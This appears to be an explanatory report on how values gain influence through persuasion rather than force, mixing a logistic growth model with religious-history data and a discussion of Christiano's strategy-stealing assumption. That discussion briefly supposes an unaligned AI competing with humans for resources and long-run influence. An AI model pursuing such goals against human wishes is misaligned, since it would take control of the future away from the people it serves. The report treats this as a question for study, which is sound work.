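# Persuasion and memetic fitness as a non-violent way for some values to gain influence

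## How values gain or lose influence without violence

A religion, political creed or moral outlook gains influence when people adopt it and loses influence when they drop it. Much of this change happens without force, through conversation, example and upbringing. Philosophers and AI researchers who think about the long-run future are interested in this process because the values that spread most easily may not be the ones most worth having. "Good values" here means whatever values are worth promoting, and the arguments do not depend on one moral theory.

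An invented example shows how persuasion alone can change the influence of values. Two communities, the Keepers and the Callers, share a valley. Each has 10,000 members, the same wealth, and as many births as deaths. The Callers believe they should persuade their neighbours to adopt their way of life, so they visit, invite people to supper and answer questions. The Keepers think that how other people live is none of their business. Every year, one Keeper in a hundred joins the Callers, and no Callers join the Keepers. After fifty years, about 6,050 Keepers remain, and their share of the valley's population has dropped from 50% to 30%. After a hundred years, it is 18%. Nobody has hurt or robbed anyone, the Callers have told no lies, and the people who moved are glad they did.

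We know only that the Callers asked people to join and the Keepers did not. The numbers would be the same if the two communities swapped all their beliefs except those about recruiting, so they don't show which way of life is better. It is still fair to doubt that the Keepers have any complaint, because people who compare two ways of life will sometimes choose the better one.

Most people's present values won some past contest for adherents, but the fact that those contests turned out well is weak evidence that the next one will. In ForeCast's interview *Consciousness and Competition*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to a similar argument about evolution with an analogy. Small fish give rise to middle-sized fish, which could give rise to big fish, and bigger fish eat smaller ones. A middle-sized fish can be glad that the process got as far as it did and still have every reason to stop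 it there.

### Adherents, resources and lasting control

The Callers' adherent share, the fraction of people who hold their values, went up in the valley. Influence is the power to shape what happens. It depends on resources and position as well as on numbers, so adherent share and influence don't always rise together.

A group that loses members does not always lose resources at the same rate. If each Keeper who leaves takes an equal share of the community's wealth, the Callers' wealth grows in step with their membership. But if the Keepers' land belongs to a common trust that leavers cannot touch, then after fifty years the Keepers have lost about two-fifths of their members and none of their land, and there is about 65% more land per remaining Keeper than at the start. This matters a lot in a market because, as Carlsmith remarks on ForeCast, markets respond to people's preferences according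 to their wealth. Wealth also buys the work of people who do not share the buyer's values. For example, the Keepers' trust can hire a Caller as its accountant. Carlsmith takes seriously a future in which AI systems do nearly all the work on behalf of human values. In that future, we could infer little about how much gets done for a cause from the number of workers who believe in it.

Control over decisions doesn't always depend on the number of adherents. It does if the valley has a council with seats in proportion to population. But if an old charter gives each community a veto over the water supply, the Keepers have the same say over water at 18% as they had at 50%. The Callers might also use a brief majority to pass a rule that no later majority can repeal, and go on governing the valley's water long after their converts have drifted away. How often anyone can do this is uncertain. Carlsmith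 points out that much writing about the future assumes people will be able to make commitments that hold through any amount of later change, and calls this a substantive empirical assumption.

Adherents, resources and control reinforce one another. Members give money and cast votes, money pays for missionaries, and whoever runs the schools has an advantage in passing on values to children. A gain in adherents therefore usually brings some gain in the other two. Headcount alone doesn't measure a value's influence, but even a rich or well-placed minority can't ignore its headcount forever, since it needs members to manage what it has, as the Keepers do to run their trust.

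### The strategy-stealing assumption

If visits and suppers work for the Callers, the obvious advice to the Keepers is to use them too. Discussions of AI have long included a general version of this advice, called the strategy-stealing assumption.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) supposes that unaligned AI (AI pursuing goals other than those people want it to pursue) controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then end up serving things humans like. That hope is reasonable only if the AI has no way of growing its share that humans cannot match. The post's assumption is that for any strategy the unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about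 as much "flexible influence", meaning influence whose holders can decide later what to use it for. Christiano specifies "flexible" because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas the AI may have known from the start.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from an argument in game theory. In certain symmetric games, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could have used it. In the comments under the essay, Christiano explains that the humans' AI would use whatever procedure its rival used to find a strategy, so it need not watch the rival and imitate it.

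The mathematics behind the 99% figure comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the players then divide one unit of "shares" based on those actions and an unknown fact about the environment, x. No share is negative, and the game is symmetric, so players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor proves that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever x is, if it knows the other side's policy.

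For the proof, suppose there are 100 players (k = 100), one of whom is the rival. Each of the other 99 adopts the rival's policy, including any randomization, and acts independently. All 100 players now follow the same policy, so by symmetry each can expect 1/100 of the shares, and the 99 together can expect 99/100. If the rival is a bloc of players, the majority divides into blocs of that size and each plays as the rival bloc does, so the majority needs no better coordination than the rival has.

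The result is modest, as Taylor agrees in reply to a commenter. It guarantees a large coalition at most its proportional share, and less when the coalition's size falls between the round fractions. A coalition with 60% of the players is guaranteed only half, the share for k = 2, and the same commenter noted that in some games coalitions arbitrarily close to two-thirds can do no better. A coalition with less than half of the players has no guarantee, which Taylor shows with a game in which every player names a number and those who named the most popular one split the prize. A majority can agree on a random number and all name it. The minority has to guess that number, so with enough numbers to choose from, its expected share can be made arbitrarily close to zero. The Keepers start at exactly half, so they lose the theorem's guarantee as soon as one family leaves.

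A further gap, which matters more for persuasion, is that each of Taylor's players belongs to one coalition for the whole game, while the Callers win by changing who belongs to which coalition. A theorem about what fixed coalitions can secure can't be used to predict how many members a coalition will gain or lose.

The assumption looks sound for gathering money. Christiano writes that an aligned AI can make money exactly as an unaligned AI does, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead", and he thinks most other kinds of resource-gathering work the same way. Apples from a Keeper's orchard fetch the same price as apples from a Caller's, whatever the owner plans to do with the money.

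Christiano notes a partial exception. People often prefer to work with others who share their values, which helps those others rather than the person with the preference. A rival can copy this practice, but benefits as much only if the rival's values are equally common. A majority can therefore steal strategies from a minority, but not the other way round. So adherent share is one of several things a group can gain, and it also affects which strategies the group can copy. When the valley was evenly split, a Keeper who preferred to trade with other Keepers had as many partners as a Caller did, but with Keepers at 18% the same policy puts them at a disadvantage.

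Christiano proposed the assumption for the sake of argument, and much of his essay discusses ways it could fail. Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in the comments, gave the example of playing chess against a superhuman machine. A player can see that the machine is getting better positions but can't do the same without letting another machine choose every move. Taylor had left a related problem open. The best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances, so one would have to copy the way a rival turns circumstances into a plan, and it isn't obvious how to infer that from the rival's actions. Readers of Christiano's essay have mostly been sceptical. In an informal poll on the page, 23 people estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. The median was 28%, and 18 of them put it below 50%. The poll measures only the opinions of volunteers on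 a specialist forum.

### Contests nobody wants and contests the winner wants

Suppose the Keepers take the advice and become just as good at recruiting. Now about a hundred people a year move in each direction. Both communities stay at 10,000, but their members give up their evenings to house calls and suppers to keep it that way. If everyone would rather be at home, this is a negative-sum dynamic, meaning competition that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. Carlsmith's standard example, which he repeats on ForeCast, is an arms race between two powers that would both prefer to spend the money on something else. Such races are hard to stop in practice, but he is fairly optimistic about them in principle, because no participant wants them to continue and better ways to bargain and make binding promises should help. The Keepers and the Callers, for example, could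 agree to stop recruiting each other's members.

In the original valley, the Callers would gain nothing from a truce. They gain about a hundred members a year at first, they are no worse off by their own standards, and they would lose out by stopping. Carlsmith's main contribution, in 2025, was to insist on distinguishing this kind of case from the arms race. He calls it a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption. One set of values has an advantage because of what those values are, and coordination does not remove it because the winner has no reason to want it removed. In his extreme example, beings settling space care only about expanding as fast as possible, and burning up a galaxy's resources would get them to the next one 1% faster. They would lose nothing they care about by burning it, while anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would hate to do so.

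The interviewer on ForeCast gives Carlsmith a more everyday example, in which gardeners produce just enough to enjoy life and industrialists want only growth. The interviewer suggests that sensible gardeners would build factories for now, secure some territory and garden later. Carlsmith answers that this approach, called strategy-stealing, sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, depending on whether the most competitive strategy destroys or damages the things the gardeners care about. The Keepers have a mild form of this problem. They think people should leave their neighbours alone, so every recruiting visit is itself a small loss for them. For the Callers it may be no loss at all, because theirs is a proselytizing value, one that includes winning others over as part of its content. They might go on calling even if nobody joined.

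The Keepers and the Callers can still make a deal if the Keepers have something the Callers want more than converts, but it will be worse for the Keepers than a truce between two groups tired of recruiting would have been. Carlsmith describes this disadvantage as a weak bargaining position, which seems right for most real groups, since few care only about growth.

Carlsmith's other candidates for failure include persuasion asymmetries, meaning that it may be easier to persuade people of some values than of others. He gives this a single line in a list that also includes values that forbid their holders to lie or cheat, winning strategies that require suffering which only one side minds causing, the need to protect fragile human bodies, and the advantage of groups that don't stop to reflect or don't care whether their values change over time. Christiano had also counted persuasion among the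 places where copying might fail. A persuasion asymmetry could just as well favour good values. Some imaginable creed could almost certainly attract more followers than one's own, so the important questions are how large such advantages are and whether the values that have them are ones people actually hold or are likely to adopt.

Carlsmith says on ForeCast that the usual remedy for this kind of failure is to keep the advantaged values from arising or from growing enough to take over, and that he is disturbed by the restrictions this could involve. In the valley, those restrictions would fall on people who invite their neighbours to supper. It therefore matters how quickly a value can gain holders through persuasion alone, and why a rival may be unable to do the same. It also matters at what point persuasion becomes a form of fighting, as it arguably does when a manipulator gets round a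 person's judgment instead of addressing it. In the meantime, people with good values must decide whether to recruit as hard as their competitors, accept a smaller share of adherents, or change the terms of the contest.

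## What memetic fitness is and how fast a value can spread

Memetic fitness is the rate at which an idea or value gains holders relative to its rivals in a given environment. In the valley, the Callers' way of life had higher memetic fitness than the Keepers'. The definition includes the environment because the same value can spread well in one place and badly in another. In a town where people resent strangers at the door, the Callers might recruit nobody.

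The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for anything that spreads through a culture by imitation, such as a tune, a fashion or a belief about God. On his account, a meme does well if it lasts and people copy it often and accurately. The idea became famous, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, memetics produced no meaningful research programme, and the modern theory of cultural evolution began with two mathematical books, one by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) and one by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985).

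Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman modelled who learns from whom. If children learn a trait only from their parents, it can't spread unless the people who have it raise more children than others do. If they also learn it from teachers, neighbours and friends, it can spread through a population within a generation. Boyd and Richerson added models of how people choose what to adopt. People may try several options and keep the one that works best, do what most people around them do, or imitate someone rich or admired. Researchers in this tradition apply the models to values as well as to skills and tools. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) defines cultural traits as those whose development depends on social learning, and includes values among them.

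A belief can have high memetic fitness and still be false. A rumour that someone has poisoned the well spreads fast whether or not the water is safe, because everyone who believes it warns their friends. Truth helps an idea spread when people can easily check it, as they can by testing the water, but most moral and religious claims are much harder to check.

A value can also spread without benefiting the people who hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* takes an example from Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, who asked why birth rates among Italian women fell in the nineteenth century from an average of around five children each. People who prefer small families leave fewer descendants, but the preference can still spread if people learn from others besides their parents. The preference lowers biological fitness but not necessarily welfare, since many of those women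 may have been glad to have fewer children.

Moral worth is a separate matter again. In the valley, the Callers grew because they recruited, whatever the merits of their way of life.

Memetic fitness is defined by how well an idea spreads, so it is circular to say that an idea spreads because it is fit. This is harmless in a definition, but explaining why a value is growing requires measuring the causes separately. These are recruitment, retention, and people who hold the value having children and raising them to hold it too.

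Suppose a value has 1,000 holders. In one year, they recruit 40 outsiders, lose 15 members who change their minds, and lose another 10 who die. They also have 25 children, 20 of whom will grow up to share the value. Counting those 20, the group has grown by 35 people, or 3.5%. If a rival group grew by 0.5% in the same year, the first group's net advantage is 3 percentage points. A group of the same size with 10 deaths, no recruits and no defectors would have grown just as fast if it had 45 children who will grow up to share its value. We can't tell from total membership whether a group grew through persuasion or births, which is the main difficulty with the historical evidence.

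### The objection that people rebuild ideas

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that a value mostly changes as it passes from one person to another, whereas counting its holders assumes that it stays the same. Someone who hears a story takes in some cues, works out what the speaker probably meant, and builds their own version from what they already know and expect. They later pass that version on. Because human minds have similar habits, they change stories in similar ways, and Sperber called the versions people tend to arrive at "attractors". If he is right, an idea may become widespread because human minds readily come up with it, and copying may have little to do with its success.

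In early Christianity, for example, the number of people called Christians could grow a hundredfold while the number holding any particular version of Christian values grew much less. Keith Hopkins (1998) notes in *Christian Number and Its Implications* that one ancient writer listed eighty varieties of heretic, another eighty-eight and a third more than a hundred and fifty, and that some of these people considered themselves the true Christians.

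Joseph Henrich and Boyd replied to Sperber in 2002 with mathematical models that assume most of what he says about minds is true. In one model, people rebuild what they learn, and strong attractors pull their versions towards a few standard forms. Everybody ends up near one of these forms, so it makes sense to count how many people are near each. Even a weak tendency to learn from some people more than others can determine which form wins. In another, individuals copy very inaccurately, but the population preserves its traditions well because errors in different directions cancel out.

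This reply seems good enough for measuring adherent share. Researchers disagree about whether cultural change counts as evolution in a full sense. Tim Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, describes a pattern of "descent with modification" reminiscent of Darwin, while the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a change in how common traits are does not by itself show that culture evolves. Dennett, in *Perspectives on Cultural Evolution*, his opening remarks to a 2014 workshop, attributed some of the disputes to misunderstandings between slightly different traditions. A growth model needs only a rule for deciding who holds a value. But Sperber's point is still a worry for anyone hoping to spread good values, since the version that spreads may not be the one they intended.

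### A model of growth

Let p be the share of a population that holds the recruiting value, and s that value's net yearly advantage over its rival. The simplest model of the contest is

dp/dt = s·p(1 − p)

where dp/dt is the speed at which the share changes. The factor p is there because more adherents can talk to more people, and the factor (1 − p) because they can only win over people who haven't joined already. Growth is slow while the value is rare, fastest when half the population holds it, and slow again when few outsiders remain. This is called logistic growth, and on a graph it makes an S-shaped curve.

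If s = 0.05 and all of it comes from recruitment, an adherent surrounded only by outsiders would win 0.05 converts a year, or one every twenty years. As the value spreads, more of the people each adherent meets have already joined, so each adherent wins fewer converts. But each outsider also meets more adherents, so the rival loses a larger fraction of its members each year. These two effects cancel exactly, so the difference between the two groups' growth rates stays at 0.05.

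The ratio of adherents to outsiders, p/(1 − p), therefore grows by a constant percentage. At 1% there is one adherent for every 99 outsiders, and at 50% the two groups are equal, so the ratio has to grow 99-fold for the value to spread from 1% to 50%. This takes the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by s, which is about 92 years with s = 0.05 and about 9 years with s = 0.5.

| Yearly advantage s | From 1% to 10% | From 1% to 50% | From 1% to 90% |
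|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 years | 9 years | 14 years |
| 0.05 | 48 years | 92 years | 136 years |
| 0.02 | 120 years | 230 years | 340 years |
| 0.01 | 240 years | 459 years | 679 years |

At s = 0.5, each early adherent wins over one person every two years and keeps them. None of the religious cases below comes close to that rate, and the report later considers whether AI could push s that high. In every row, about half of the time it takes to reach 50% is spent going from 1% to 10%, when the value still looks marginal.

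Differences in birth rates add to or subtract from s. If the rival's members have more children and its population would grow 3 percentage points a year faster without any switching, s falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and the 92 years become 230. An advantage of 0.03 is large but plausible. A community has roughly that advantage if its women raise five children each, its neighbours' women raise two, and generations are thirty years apart. If the rival's birth advantage were above 0.05, the recruiting value's share of the population would shrink even if it won converts every year. The model leaves out the fact that a rival can copy some contributions to s more easily than others.

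In the valley, one Keeper in a hundred left every year, no matter how many Callers there were to visit them. With two communities of equal size, the logistic rule with s = 0.02 gives the same initial flow of a hundred people a year, but the flow per Keeper increases as Callers become more numerous. After fifty years the Keepers have 27% of the population under the logistic rule, compared with 30% in the valley, and after a hundred years they have 12% compared with 18%. The logistic rule is more realistic when conversion happens through personal contact.

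So far everyone who joins stays, and the rival's share falls towards zero. Now suppose that a fraction e of adherents give the value up each year and go back to the rival. The equation becomes

dp/dt = s·p(1 − p) − e·p

Here s covers only what the value gains before these exits. Growth stops when s(1 − p) = e, at a share of 1 − e/s. For s = 0.05 and e = 0.02, that share is 60%, where every hundred adherents win two people a year and lose two. The value takes about 190 years to grow from 1% to half the population. The rival falls from 99% to 40% and stays there indefinitely. If e is larger than s, the recruiting value dies out.

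Conformity can also let the losing side keep some members. *A mathematical model of social group competition* (Abrams, Yaple and Wiener, 2010) describes two groups, religious and unaffiliated, competing for members. An individual's chance of converting to a group is proportional to x to the power a, multiplied by u, where x is the group's size and u is its "perceived utility", a number between 0 and 1 that covers everything that draws people in, from economic benefits to moral agreement. The other group has utility 1 − u. When a = 1, the result is the logistic equation again, with s proportional to 2u − 1, and the group with the higher utility wins completely, however small it was to begin with.

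The outcome is quite different for other values of a. If u = 0.6, a moderate advantage, and a = 2, so that people are strongly drawn to crowds, the more attractive group dies out unless it starts with more than 40% of the population. With the same u and a = 0.5, so that size matters less, the two groups coexist, with the more attractive one at about 69%. A value that people find more attractive therefore doesn't always take over, even in a model with no births and no force.

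Abrams and colleagues fitted the model to data on the growth of non-affiliation in 85 regions. The fitted utility of being unaffiliated was 0.70 in the Swiss canton of Schwyz and 0.56 in the Netherlands, so s is about three times as large in Schwyz. They found that a = 1 was a reasonable choice and concluded that religion in these societies was heading towards extinction. The fit is good, but the conclusion goes far beyond what it shows, because data from the rising part of an S-curve contain little information about where the curve will level off. The error was low over a broad range of values around a = 1, and they acknowledge that a small group can survive indefinitely if a is slightly below 1. *An improved mathematical model of social group competition* (2011) changes the assumptions about how utility depends on group size. It also fits the available data well, but its forecast is qualitatively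 different.

### Early Christianity

The best-known attempt to measure s for a real religion is sociologist Rodney Stark's *Conversion and Christian Growth*, the opening chapter of his 1996 book *The Rise of Christianity*. Stark wanted to know whether the church must have grown at a miraculous speed. He assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40. The Acts of the Apostles gives higher figures, with 5,000 believers soon after the Crucifixion and later many thousands in Jerusalem, but the city probably had no more than 20,000 inhabitants, and ancient writers used large numbers for effect. Stark also mentions a modern exaggeration, in which a Toronto magazine reported 10,000 Hare Krishna members in the city in 1984, but researchers who checked found 80.

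If the number of Christians grew by 40% a decade, it would rise from 1,000 in AD 40 to about 6 million in AD 300. That is 3.4% a year, which corresponds to s = 0.034 in an empire of 60 million people. This growth doesn't require a miracle, since a congregation of a hundred had to add only three or four people a year.

The growth would have been hard to notice for a long time. On the version of this curve that Hopkins plots, there were about 7,400 Christians in the year 100 and 210,000 in 200, or about one person in 285 in the empire. Herodian, who lived at the time, does not mention them in his history of the empire from 180 to 238. The growth rate had stayed the same, but the number of Christians did not become large enough to worry an emperor until the third century.

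Bart Ehrman's *How Fast Did Early Christianity Grow* reports that experts found numerous flaws in the reasoning of Stark's book and objected especially to its uncritical use of ancient sources. Ehrman considers the calculations the book's most significant part but disputes the starting number. His *Playing with the Numbers of Christians* starts with about 20 people who believed that Jesus had risen from the dead, so the church must grow 56% a decade to reach 6 million by 312. With 40 people, the rate is a little under 53%. Starting with one-fiftieth of Stark's number changes the rate surprisingly little, because a somewhat higher rate, compounded over nearly three centuries, makes up for the smaller start.

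A wrong final number would not change the rate much either, but the bigger problem is that nobody counted Christians at the start or the end. Hopkins describes the figures along the line as "guesstimates, not facts" and uses the line only to test other claims. He also doubts that "Christian" was a clear category. Church leaders may have counted occasional visitors, rich patrons, and people who attended Christian meetings but still sacrificed to the old gods. Membership also fell at times, and many Christians deserted during the persecution under the emperor Decius in 250–251.

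Some independent support comes from Egypt. The historian Roger Bagnall had estimated the Christian share of the Egyptian population from personal names in surviving papyri, and Stark did not know of this work when he chose his numbers. In *Easter, Early Christians, and Cliodynamics*, Peter Turchin fitted a logistic curve to Bagnall's estimates and got one very close to Stark's. He then found a list of pagan and Christian holders of high Roman office between 324 and 455, and the Christian share lay close to the same curve. Turchin regards this as a successful prediction. The names are real evidence, although they reflect the parents' religion more than that of the person named. The office-holders are weaker evidence because emperors appointed them, and nearly all the emperors in those years were Christian and had reason to favour other Christians.

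Even if 40% a decade is right, it is the church's total growth rate, which includes births as well as conversions. Stark suggests that Christians may have had more children than pagans. The standard modern comparison, with the Mormon church, has the same weakness. Ehrman, in *How Many Early Christians Were There and When*, accepts that a religion can grow at 40% a decade because the Mormon church did so for most of its history, but Mormons have been known for large families as well as for missionaries. When a reader asked Turchin why some movements sustain such growth while others don't, he answered that nobody knows yet.

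### Switching and births since 2010

Modern surveys do better because they ask people which religion they grew up in and which they have now. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) combines more than 2,700 censuses and surveys. For each religious group, the table shows the change in its share of the population, its birth rate, and how many people joined and left per hundred people aged 18 to 54 who grew up in it.

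| Group | Share of world population, 2020 | Change since 2010 | Joined per 100 raised | Left per 100 raised | Children per woman, 2010–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% | −1.8 points | 5.5 | 17.1 | 2.7 |
| Muslims | 25.6% | +1.8 points | about 1 | about 1 | 3.1 |
| Unaffiliated | 24.2% | +0.9 points | 24.2 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Hindus | 14.9% | no change | about 1 | about 1 | near the world average |
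| Buddhists | 4.1% | −0.8 points | 12.3 | 22.1 | 1.6 |

Christianity and Islam are the two great missionary religions, but neither was gaining much from switching. Christians lost a net 11.6 people for every 100 raised Christian, and their share of the world's population would have fallen further without their high birth rate. Muslims' share grew by 1.8 percentage points, almost entirely because Muslims are young and have large families. The religiously unaffiliated gained the most from switching, though they have no common creed and few missionaries. The recent record therefore doesn't support the claim that the values people promote most actively spread the most.

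The claim might still hold in a weaker form. "Unaffiliated" describes people who left a religion, and they may have left because of schooling, wealth or the example of friends, all of which spread values without anyone trying to recruit. Pew's categories are also too broad to capture moves from one Christian church to another, and a church that recruits vigorously might gain many of its converts that way.

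Buddhism recruits well but retains poorly. Relative to its size, it attracted more than twice as many newcomers as Christianity but still had a net loss, because 22% of people raised Buddhist had left. This loss, combined with low birth rates, made Buddhists the only major religious group to shrink between 2010 and 2020, by 19 million people. Jehovah's Witnesses, who are known for recruiting door to door, have a similar problem. In a 2014 Pew survey of Americans, about two-thirds of adults raised as Witnesses no longer considered themselves members.

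Most people keep the religion they were raised in. Pew Research Center (2025) estimates that 10% of adults under 55 who grew up in a religion have left it for another or for none. The other 90% still identify with their childhood religion, though their beliefs may have changed. Births and retention therefore play a large part in any religion's growth, even a missionary one's.

In the growth model's terms, the world's religions are gaining and losing share slowly. The Muslim share rose from 23.8% to 25.6% in ten years, which implies an s of about 0.01 against everybody else combined, most of it from births and age. For the unaffiliated, s is about 0.005. At a steady 0.01, a value would need more than 450 years to grow from 1% to half the population. The number of Christians meanwhile grew by 122 million even as their share fell, so a value can lose share to its rivals for a long time and still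 have many adherents.

These data have gaps. Pew Research Center had no figures on switching for 84 countries and territories with 8% of the world's population, and assumed that nobody there switched. The surveys record whether people aged 18 to 54 had switched by the time of the interview, so some of the switching happened before 2010. They also miss parents who keep their religion but don't pass it on, and there is little international data on how often that happens. None of these gaps looks big enough to turn the Christian loss into a gain.

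### Groups that lack one source of growth

The Shakers, a Christian sect that came from England to America in 1774, are close to a natural experiment because they welcomed converts and forbade their members to have children. An adult who joins at thirty and dies at seventy is a member for forty years, so a celibate group has to recruit about 2.5% of its membership every year to stay the same size, and more if anyone leaves. The Shakers recruited enough people for several decades, and by the mid-nineteenth century they had several thousand members. They also took in orphans and other people's children, many of whom left when they grew up. Then recruitment slowed, and today only a handful of Shakers remain, in one village in Maine.

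The Druze, by contrast, closed their faith to converts in the eleventh century, and there are still about a million of them, mostly in Syria, Lebanon and Israel. Parents pass the faith on, and the community strongly discourages marriage to outsiders. In the model, their recruitment and exit rates are both close to zero, so their numbers depend on births. Hindus, a much larger group, kept a steady share of the world's population from 2010 to 2020 with hardly anyone joining or leaving.

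The Parsis of India descend from Zoroastrians who left Iran after the Muslim conquest. They too have traditionally refused converts, and their number in India's census fell from about 115,000 in 1941 to 57,000 in 2011. Parsis marry late and have few children, and many communities have not accepted the children of women who marry outsiders. A group that refuses converts can last for a thousand years if it has enough children and they stay, but it has no other source of members when births fall.

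Simple models don't easily explain why such communities survive. Abrams and colleagues simulated 500 people in two cliques, with links inside a clique a hundred times as common as links between them. One group still took over and the other disappeared, as in a fully mixed society, but it took longer. Yet Turchin points out that a pocket of Zoroastrians never disappeared even in Iran, although his curve for the spread of Islam there comes close to 100%. One likely reason is that persuadable people convert earlier, so those who remain are the most committed and the best at keeping their children in the group. The simulations leave out this effect because they make every member of the shrinking group as easy to convert as the first.

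### Conquest and state backing

Most of the large expansions in religious history had armies or governments behind them at some stage. Muslim rulers governed Iran and Spain before most of the people there became Muslims, and non-Muslims paid a special tax. Christianity spread through the Americas with European conquest. Persuasion was one cause of growth among several in these cases, and we can't tell from headcounts how much it contributed. Government influence also affects the Pew figures. China, where the state promotes atheism, has an unaffiliated majority, and in some Muslim countries leaving Islam is a crime, which would lower the exit rate whatever people privately believed.

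An S-shaped curve doesn't show whether a value spread by persuasion or by pressure. Turchin finds that conversion to Islam in Iran and Spain also followed a logistic curve, taking about three centuries to go from small numbers to near saturation. If that means from 1% to 99%, s was about 0.03, close to the figure for Christians in the Roman Empire, which sometimes killed them. Conversion may spread through families and friendships at much the same speed whoever is in power. Or the similar rates may be a coincidence, with taxes and ambition driving conversion in Iran, and preaching and charity driving it in Rome.

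The clearest large case of growth without force is the Christian church before Constantine, the first emperor to convert. The state opposed the church, though less than legend suggests. Hopkins argues that systematic, empire-wide persecution only began in 250, and that the danger helped to hold Christians together. On the usual guess, persuasion and births brought the church to about 10% of the empire in under three centuries. At s = 0.034, it would have reached half by about 365 without the state's help. But it had that help from 312 onwards, and Hopkins counts the fourth century, after the church's alliance with the state, as one of its two great periods of growth. So nobody knows whether the church would have levelled off at 20% or 60% if it had continued to rely on persuasion and births.

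Persuasion also played a part in Constantine's backing, since Christians had won him over first. His conversion added only one person to their number, but it gave them the favour of a government that ruled some 60 million people, most of them still pagans.

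## Why a value may be unable to copy a more persuasive rival

Julian, the last pagan emperor of Rome, tried to copy the Christians. In the early 360s he told a high priest in Galatia to set up hostels for strangers and give grain to the poor, and complained that Christians were feeding pagan beggars as well as their own. Hostels and grain were easy enough to copy, but he may not have been able to copy the Christian demand to give up every other god, since a paganism that made that demand would have been a different religion. Julian died in 363 after less than two years in power, too soon to show how much copying would have helped him.

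The same difficulty is at the centre of an argument about the future of good values:

1. Values gain adherents through persuasion.
2. Some values gain more adherents this way than others do.
3. Part of that advantage comes from the value itself, so people with other values can't copy it without changing what they value.
4. Adherents bring influence.
5. Nothing offsets the effect.

Therefore, some good values lose influence.

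The argument's premises show at most that less persuasive values lose influence. None of them is about good values, so the conclusion follows only if some good values are less persuasive than the rivals they actually face.

### Small advantages that last

Most people keep the religion they were raised in, which is a reason to doubt that persuasion matters much. Argument between strangers seems to achieve even less. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) covers discussions of social, moral and political questions on the forum from 2013 to 2015. Of the 23,095 people who took part, 91.3% never earned a delta. Some of them only posted opinions and never tried to persuade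 anyone, but the success rate is still low for a forum where people ask to be persuaded.

This is compatible with the argument, which requires only a small, steady flow of converts. In the growth model, a value can go from marginal to majority within a century even if each early adherent wins only one convert every twenty years. Each conversion also spreads the value further, since a convert's children usually grow up with it.

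A more serious doubt is whether any value stays ahead for that long. Carlsmith remarks that competitiveness doesn't form a single ranking. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and there can be loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the Callers had an advantage of 0.05 for thirty years and the Keepers then had it for the next thirty, both communities would end up where they began. So the second premise is true but too weak, because the argument needs some values to have an advantage that outlasts fashions and gifted preachers. Whether any do depends on where the advantage comes from.

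### Technique, willingness and content

Suppose, using invented figures, that the Callers' advantage over the Keepers is 0.05 a year and that we could divide it by cause. Technique contributes 0.01, because the Callers know when to visit, what to cook and how to answer the usual questions. Willingness contributes 0.03, because the Callers go out and recruit, and some frighten waverers with talk of what happens to people who refuse. The appeal of the content contributes the last 0.01. Even when a Caller and a Keeper put their cases equally well and equally often, slightly more people prefer what the Caller describes.

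Anyone can copy a rival's persuasion techniques. The Keepers can hold suppers, train speakers and find out which questions people ask without going against their beliefs.

Whether people are willing to copy a more persuasive rival's methods depends on what kind of values they hold. Some values concern results, such as fewer people going hungry, and someone who cares only about results can use any method that works. Other values partly concern conduct, such as telling the truth or leaving the neighbours in peace. People who hold these values can't lie or pester others to promote them without giving up part of what they value. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, competitors all do the same things and differ only in how they use what they gain. Carlsmith therefore finds it unsurprising that the assumption came from a broadly consequentialist tradition, which judges actions by their results.

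The Keepers can't copy the appeal of the Callers' doctrines and remain Keepers, because adopting those doctrines to get the last 0.01 would make them Callers.

| What the Keepers match | Callers' remaining advantage | Time for the Callers to go from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 92 years |
| Technique | 0.04 | 115 years |
| Technique and willingness | 0.01 | about 460 years |

Willingness makes the biggest difference in this example, and it combines willingness to recruit with willingness to frighten people, which the Keepers could treat separately. If recruiting accounts for 0.02 of the 0.03 and frightening people for 0.01, Keepers who learned to recruit but refused to frighten anyone would face a remaining advantage of 0.02, which corresponds to 230 years. Whether they should also adopt the harsh methods is a question for later.

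Real advantages don't add up this neatly. A good speaker gets more out of an appealing message than a dull speaker does, and an appealing message wins nobody if no one delivers it. But there is some evidence that willingness to argue matters a lot. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh compared 226 people who had earned at least three deltas with 226 who had earned none. On average, the two groups were about equally close in values to the people they argued with, but the successful group had joined many more discussions. This is partly because more attempts give more chances to succeed, but for the same reason, people whose values are against trying to persuade others have fewer chances.

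Scruples can also make people more persuasive. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little considers why anyone would listen to a speaker who they know is trying to change their mind. One answer he reviews is that the speaker has a reputation for honesty to protect. If everyone in the valley knows that Keepers never lie, they will trust a Keeper's word more than a Caller's. This works among neighbours who can check claims and remember who made them. It helps much less against a recruiter who passes through once, or one whose claims are about the next world.

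### Simple ideologies and subtle values

Christiano worries about asymmetric persuasion, in which it may be easier to persuade people of a simple ideology than of a subtle set of values, given equal skill and effort. He credits this concern to Wei Dai.

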